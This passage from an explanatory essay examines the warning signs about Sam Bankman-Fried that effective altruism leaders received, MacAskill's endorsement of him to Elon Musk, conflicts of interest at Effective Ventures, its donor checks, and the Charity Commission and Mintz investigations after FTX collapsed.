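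No account describes the board removing him for misconduct, but even in MacAskill's version, the bad feeling from Alameda was one reason for easing him out. Most likely, the trustees never reached a finding about the allegations, and a general overhaul of the board later gave everyone a polite way to end an awkward arrangement.

### Signals in 2021 and 2022

No source says that anyone warned an EA leader about the fraud that later brought down FTX. The early Alameda employees who spoke to TIME had no "smoking gun" and did not foresee anything on that scale. Vaughan said he was not accusing the Future Fund's staff of knowing about it. The managers' claims in 2018 that Bankman-Fried misreported numbers and kept bad news from investors come close to an allegation of fraud. But that fraud would have been against Alameda's wealthy backers, a year before FTX had any customers.

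By late 2021 many of the early critics had changed their minds or stopped objecting. Alameda had not collapsed, and FTX was worth billions. MacAskill says that former staff, investors and advisers with old grievances traded on FTX, took Future Fund grants or worked as regrantors. Some people with job offers from the FTX Foundation asked prominent former staff for advice, and as far as he knows nobody told them to refuse. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried once their predictions of failure proved wrong. As a commenter pointed out, these people also had a financial interest in staying close to FTX, so their silence is weaker evidence that they had really changed their minds than MacAskill suggests. A successful crypto investor from outside the movement also told MacAskill "He is a god" when MacAskill asked about Bankman-Fried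 before starting to advise the Future Fund.

Another commenter under *Personal reflections* had recorded a forecast in November 2021 that gave a 10% chance per year of FTX customers losing their funds, through hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. The commenter also worried that FTX was spending dollars recklessly, partly to prop up the price of its own token, and argued against closer ties between the movement and Bankman-Fried. They told one person all of this, but that person did not seem alarmed and later forgot most of it. They tried to discuss it with others but mostly failed, because people were busy, uninterested or nervous about sharing sensitive information. The commenter thought that little of it had reached MacAskill, partly because many people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

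The forecast is unusually good evidence of what someone believed, because the commenter checked the log. They had at first remembered predicting losses only for investors and the Future Fund, but corrected themselves when they found that the prediction also covered customers. In March 2022 they lowered the figure to 5%, still nearly four times the 1.3% that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave that month for a default on customer funds in 2022. The commenter nevertheless kept some savings on FTX and lost them.

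Around the middle of 2022, as crypto prices fell, Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he wanted to give away less than he had planned. MacAskill told Greenberg that this was one of the few warning signs he could find in retrospect. It was a weak sign, because Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth had roughly halved and he still planned to give away about $100 million over the next year.

A potentially more serious message appeared in July 2022 in a private Slack group where senior figures in the movement discussed threats to its reputation, among other things. After FTX failed, Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in the New Yorker that a member of the group had passed on a remark by someone in government. The official had reportedly been investigating a person for a type of crime and then realised that this person sat on CEA's board, or perhaps ran EA. The member said the remark was about Bankman-Fried,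 and added in follow-up messages that some people thought he regularly broke laws to make money, and that his reputation might get much worse.

Another participant told Lewis-Kraus that the messages drew little response beyond thanks for raising the matter, but could not imagine that they had gone unnoticed. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he did not recall seeing them. A commenter under *Personal reflections* took the exchange as a reason to believe that the movement's public relations staff were already working on the problem, though the member had only imagined that they were.

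Lewis-Kraus quoted the messages, so there is little doubt about their wording. They are far less certain evidence of an investigation. The information was second-hand when it reached the group, and the official was wrong about the board, which Bankman-Fried had left three years earlier. The published wording leaves out the type of crime, and the Department of Justice declined to comment. The member also presented the matter as a risk to the movement's image, which may be one reason nobody seems to have asked whether the suspicion was true.

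Two months later, in September 2022, MacAskill did ask an FTX executive whether anything was wrong with the company. He was visiting the Bahamas, where Michael Lewis, who was there researching his biography of Bankman-Fried, told him that FTX had been trying to raise money in the Middle East, including from Saudi investors. MacAskill disliked the idea of taking Saudi money and found it odd that FTX needed it. He put the question to Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering and the insider he knew best apart from Bankman-Fried. They discussed it briefly, and Singh said nothing was wrong. Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud, and MacAskill says he is still unsure how much Singh knew at the time.

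## Whether the leaders should have acted differently

The dispute is about whether, after the complaints of 2018, MacAskill and Beckstead should have worked on Bankman-Fried's philanthropy while serving as EV trustees, and whether MacAskill should have praised him in public. The critics discussed below do not claim that any leader of effective altruism outside FTX knew about the fraud, and nobody has shown that any did.

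### Three accounts of what went wrong

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill argues that by late 2021 events seemed to have refuted the complaints. He says the Alameda dispute had taught him that Bankman-Fried might be difficult to work with. But Alameda and FTX then prospered and attracted investors such as Sequoia and BlackRock, which suggested to him that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. He also cites the former staff who went on to deal with FTX and its foundation, and Metaculus forecasters' estimate of a 1.3% chance of a default.

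Shortly after the collapse, he heard from one of the main people in the 2018 walkout, probably the one who disliked Bankman-Fried most. This person was as surprised as anyone, thought it reasonable to see the split as a typical co-founder falling-out, and had started trading on FTX.

Rebecca Kagan, a former trustee of EV US, has stated the opposite view most directly. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she wrote that she resigned in 2023 over "significant disagreements" with the board and with EA leaders, particularly about their actions before and after the collapse. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the movement to FTX. She named no one and gave no examples, so much of the reason to believe her is that she was a trustee during EV's response to the collapse and probably saw material that outsiders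 have not.

Kagan did not say why leaders ignored the signs, but one of TIME's sources, who had worked closely with MacAskill at an EA organisation, blamed Bankman-Fried's wealth: "If [Bankman-Fried] wasn't super wealthy, nobody would have given him another chance." The source called this greed for access to money, "with a philosopher twist". Bankman-Fried's wealth does explain why MacAskill got back in touch with him in 2021. But MacAskill advised the fund without pay, and nothing public suggests that he wanted the money for himself. If the source is right, he was tempted by what the money could do for causes he believed in.

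In a third account, nobody in particular is to blame. A commenter under *Personal reflections* suggested that plenty of information had been circulating, but that no one thought it was their job to check whether Bankman-Fried was "fine" and there was no central person to receive it. The replies lent this some support, because people disagreed about whose job it should have been. One had taken concerns to CEA's community health team and found it short of resources. Another said that the team dealt with problems between people and could not have assessed a business. A third thought that checking businesses was outside the movement's scope altogether, and someone answered that any charity has to consider whether its leaders and major donors are suitable. Others named Beckstead, who ran the foundation and had long experience of grantmaking.

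This third account fits much of what happened in 2021 and 2022, when one person forgot a warning about FTX's finances and another assumed that public relations staff were handling a rumour of a criminal investigation. It fits MacAskill less well, because he did not need a central person to bring the facts together for him. He had heard the complaints of 2018, sat on the board of a charity that took the money, and advised the fund that gave it.

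### What FTX's success could prove

FTX's growth was good evidence against one of the 2018 complaints, that Bankman-Fried ran his company too badly for it to survive. It was weak evidence of his honesty, because dishonest founders can also succeed, at least for a while. Alameda's managers had accused him of misreporting numbers and hiding bad results from investors, and anyone who took that accusation seriously had reason to distrust the figures new investors were relying on.

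People seem to have merged the two kinds of complaint. The former employee who conceded "epistemic defeat" wrote that Bankman-Fried had "comprehensively won on our biggest concrete disagreements". But the examples this person gave were predictions that Alameda would blow up and that FTX was a bad idea. Getting those wrong was a good reason to be humbler about business forecasts, though it did not change what staff had seen in 2018.

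MacAskill no longer sees investors as a safeguard against fraud. He told Greenberg that a venture capitalist loses the same money whether a company turns out to be fraudulent or merely unprofitable, and so has little reason to look hard for fraud. A commenter under Kagan's post argued that an investor who expected FTX to more than double in value could accept a 20% or 30% chance of fraud. Even if fraud meant losing everything, a 30% chance of fraud and a 70% chance of doubling the money would give an expected gain of 40%. That calculation leaves out the lawsuits and damage to its reputation that a charity also faces if it accepts stolen money.

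Another commenter there asked why charities should have noticed a fraud that large investors, with better access and more reason to look, had missed. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks EV should have detected the fraud, but a weaker one to Kagan, who complains that leaders promoted Bankman-Fried despite warning signs.

The Metaculus figure has a similar weakness. Most of the forecasters presumably had only public information and knew nothing of what Alameda's managers had said in private. MacAskill knew some of it, so he could not assume that the 1.3% already reflected it. The forecast was also made two months after he began advising the fund.

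MacAskill now thinks it would have been most useful to know how badly FTX was governed. It had no functional board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. He draws on Eugene Soltes's *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime, which found that offenders often had good reputations beforehand. Greenberg objected that some character traits might still make a person five or ten times as likely to commit fraud. MacAskill thought that was probably true, but doubted that anyone could measure such traits reliably.

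The point about governance also counts against the leaders, because MacAskill or Beckstead could have asked who sat on FTX's board without first deciding who had been right in 2018. A commenter under *Personal reflections* asked MacAskill whether he had known in late 2021 that FTX had no board, and whether anyone on the Future Fund's team had raised it, but no answer from him appears there. FTX did have its 2021 accounts audited, which reassured the commenter who had earlier forecast a 10% yearly risk to customers' money. But according to a commenter under Kagan's post, the two audit firms gave no opinion on FTX's internal financial controls and stated this clearly in their reports.

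Asking about the board is the clearest example of something the leaders could reasonably have done at the time. It probably would not have exposed the fraud, but it would have given them a reason to be more careful.

### Former critics with something to gain

MacAskill relies heavily on how former Alameda staff behaved once FTX was thriving. The commenter who pointed to the staff's financial interest in FTX called this evidence "completely meaningless" and added that people who kept away were worse off for it, both personally and professionally.

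That goes too far, because some of the behaviour involved personal risk. MacAskill told Greenberg that one person who had left kept most of their life savings on FTX, and nobody does that to please a funder. Accepting a grant, working as a regrantor or congratulating Beckstead on his new job risked nothing and might bring something in return, so these actions are much weaker evidence.

Even the savings mainly show that people expected to get their money back. A trader can use an exchange without thinking that its owner is honest. MacAskill says that, as far as he remembers, the former staff he was in touch with during 2022 did not raise any concerns. He does not say whether he asked them, and they might have been reluctant to volunteer old grievances against Bankman-Fried to someone who was advising his foundation.

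### Vouching for Bankman-Fried

On 29 March 2022, a month after the Future Fund launched, MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter. He wrote that his "collaborator" Bankman-Fried had also been interested in buying it and "making it better for the world". Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had huge amounts of money. As Bove (2022) reported in *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer*, MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried was worth about $24 billion and could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, possibly $8 billion, and perhaps $15 billion with outside financing.

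Musk then asked, "You vouch for him?" According to TIME, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well".

The messages became public through a lawsuit in September 2022, several weeks before FTX failed. MacAskill explained them in *Personal reflections* two years after sending them. Bankman-Fried had thought that Twitter was a good investment that would leave him more to give away, and that blockchain technology might help with moderating content. MacAskill had no strong view on either idea and wanted only to introduce the two men. He had been in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which in 2022 would have been more than $100 billion.

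This explains why MacAskill introduced Bankman-Fried to Musk, but not why he vouched for him. In a forum discussion from November 2022, *Will MacAskill’s role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*, one commenter saw nothing wrong with putting two contacts in touch. Another replied that MacAskill had named sums and then vouched enthusiastically for Bankman-Fried when Musk asked him to. A third, who had not seen those messages, agreed that MacAskill had done more than make an introduction. A fourth admitted to feeling uneasy about the messages before the collapse but keeping quiet, partly to avoid tarnishing the movement.

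Musk could have bankers look at Bankman-Fried's finances. He wanted MacAskill's judgement because MacAskill knew Bankman-Fried personally. MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried's dedication to humanity's future, which he had seen for himself. But Musk was considering Bankman-Fried as a business partner, and former business partners had complained to MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in that role. A text message was too short for a full reference, but MacAskill could still have made the introduction and said that he knew Bankman-Fried only through philanthropy.

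Others got carried away too. Nearly a month later Michael Grimes, a senior banker at Morgan Stanley, recommended Bankman-Fried to Musk as an "ultra genius", according to Bove. Musk wondered whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion in cash, and they never made a deal.

MacAskill also praised Bankman-Fried to much larger audiences. In a 2022 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" and said that the Future Fund could be "an enormous inflection point for EA". Elsewhere he presented Bankman-Fried as a success for earning to give who planned to give away 99% of his wealth. He also wrote that it was "awesome" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan who drove a Corolla.

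Some people have accused MacAskill of misrepresenting how Bankman-Fried lived, because MacAskill had visited the luxury resort in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine others. MacAskill says he believed what he said. He had asked Nishad Singh about the penthouse, and Singh told him that the island had few other places suitable for bringing staff together. The cramped, shabby offices made this believable. Bankman-Fried also cooked his own dinners and seemed to take no holidays. The press had shown the penthouse, so it was no secret. After the collapse, MacAskill listened again to Bankman-Fried's interview with 80,000 Hours and noticed him saying that he liked nice apartments.

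MacAskill's account is convincing on this point. The Corolla remark wrongly treated a cheap car as a sign of good character, and MacAskill has since written that there was a "crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried.

Greenberg told MacAskill that a movement should check a spokesperson even more carefully than a donor. MacAskill said that no one had planned to make Bankman-Fried a figurehead, and that the most he himself had done to link Bankman-Fried with EA was to join the Future Fund and appear on its website. He had also tried to keep some distance by giving the fund its own name and arguing against a non-profit media venture that Bankman-Fried wanted to start. He did this because he was wary of crypto companies in general, not because of anything about Bankman-Fried's character. MacAskill was worried at first when a crypto billionaire became a public face of the movement, but the press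 coverage was so favourable that he stopped worrying.

Greenberg's distinction seems right. EV returned its FTX money, but an endorsement is much harder to take back, and it reaches people who have no way of knowing what the endorser has heard. MacAskill could have advised the fund and said little about its donor. The critics' case against him is strongest on his endorsement of Bankman-Fried, and he now says he hates having helped Bankman-Fried's reputation at all.

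### Conflicts of interest

The Charity Commission examined the double roles in its inquiry into EV UK, which it closed in May 2024. It found no evidence of "unmanaged conflicts of interest" over the money from the FTX Foundation, and no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The Commission had used its legal powers to get documents from the trustees and third parties, so its findings did not rest only on what EV told it.

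The same report lists weaknesses that should have worried any board. Beckstead and MacAskill had roles at both the charity and the foundation, and it was unclear which they were acting for at any given time. EV UK's governing document contained rules on conflicts of interest, but trustees and staff had no formal training in what counted as a conflict or how to raise one. Until October 2022, the month before FTX failed, new trustees had no duty to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. The charity had also failed to follow its financial policies or review them regularly as its income grew.

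An earlier rule requiring new trustees to declare their interests would have made little difference, because neither man had an FTX role when he joined the board. The board needed a rule that made sitting trustees report new interests as they arose.

Effective Ventures (2024) responded that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing", which fairly describes the findings on the trustees' conduct. But it also quoted the Commission's conclusion that EV had "sought to put these things right", meaning the weaknesses in its governance.

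The inquiry covered only the British charity, while about 84% of the FTX money went to EV US. It also addressed a narrower problem than the one that concerns critics. Merely accepting a large gift seldom harms a charity, so a trustee can welcome one without acting against the charity's interests. The greater danger was that the two trustees who knew most about Bankman-Fried also had the most reason to think well of him, so neither could give the rest of the board an independent opinion of him.

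### What checks EV made

EV, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had already had trouble with a crypto donor. In October 2020 American authorities charged the exchange BitMEX and several people involved in it, including its co-founder Ben Delo, a major donor to EA causes. In an entry added to the *Operations update on donations* (2020) in February 2021, CEA's operations team reported that lawyers were helping to draw up a policy for checking all donors. An outside firm was already researching everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year, and another company was tracing where cryptocurrency donations came from. The new practices applied to every organisation legally within CEA.

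FTX's gifts in 2022 were more than a thousand times that threshold, so under this policy somebody should have checked FTX or Bankman-Fried. EV has never confirmed that such a check took place or published its result. Robinson, who took charge of EV US after the collapse, has written that a policy existed before November 2022 but that he was unsure how much effort went into researching donors. One commenter under *Personal reflections* thought that the larger EA organisations had probably looked into FTX and decided to take the money anyway. Another argued that a donor giving tens of millions a year needs a tailored investigation, whatever the routine policy.

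A routine check would probably have found nothing, because such checks mostly search for existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and prosecutors did not charge Bankman-Fried until after FTX failed. Tracing a crypto gift back to FTX would not have shown that FTX owed the money to its customers. Robinson thinks that even the stricter procedures EV has adopted since the collapse would probably have missed the fraud, and that finding it would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

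But EV could have learned about 2018 without an outside firm. Bankman-Fried had sat on one of its boards, one of its trustees had spoken to the people who fell out with him, and CEA had employed some of them. EV could have started a serious check by asking those people what had happened and whether they would take his money. Many might have said they would, but EV would at least have had their answers and the reasons for its decision on record.

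### The Mintz investigation

EV hired the law firm Mintz soon after the collapse to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Halperin (2023), who led the work, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that brought the case against Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses, and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud.

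EV has not published any view Mintz may also have formed on how leaders had handled the earlier complaints. EV said it withheld the details because publishing them could reveal what people had said in confidence and could waive legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep its dealings with its lawyers out of court. These are good reasons to keep interview notes private, but they less clearly justify saying nothing about any mistakes Mintz found. EV's lawyers may have feared, however, that even a summary would put the privilege at risk.

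Kagan called the inquiry narrow, because it was mainly about EV's own legal exposure, and asked for an external investigation with public results. Rob Bensinger, who supported her in the comments, had described the inquiry similarly but partly took this back. He now understood that its main aim was to reduce legal risk, but that the lawyers had looked at somewhat more topics, possibly including conflict-of-interest policies. EV has said it also wanted to know whether anyone had done things that should affect their fitness for influential positions. Outsiders cannot tell how far Mintz pursued that question without the terms of the inquiry.

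The investigation also kept the main witnesses from speaking publicly. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but he recalls that Mintz feared it would influence other witnesses and indicated that the firm might consider resigning if he published it. That month, he and Beckstead both cited the investigation when they declined to answer TIME's questions. MacAskill gave his own account only a year later.

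Some people doubt that a wider inquiry would be worthwhile. A commenter under Kagan's post argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and that no one would trust a bank that relied mainly on its executives hearing gossip to protect it. On this view, the movement should look into audits and financial controls, and would learn little from investigating who heard what about Bankman-Fried.

Another commenter replied that "rumour" was a misleading word for colleagues' accounts of serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. According to TIME, MacAskill had used the same word in 2018 to dismiss doubts about Bankman-Fried. The commenter also asked whether any leader had suspected that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and decided that backing him was worth the risk. No public evidence shows that anyone reasoned this way.
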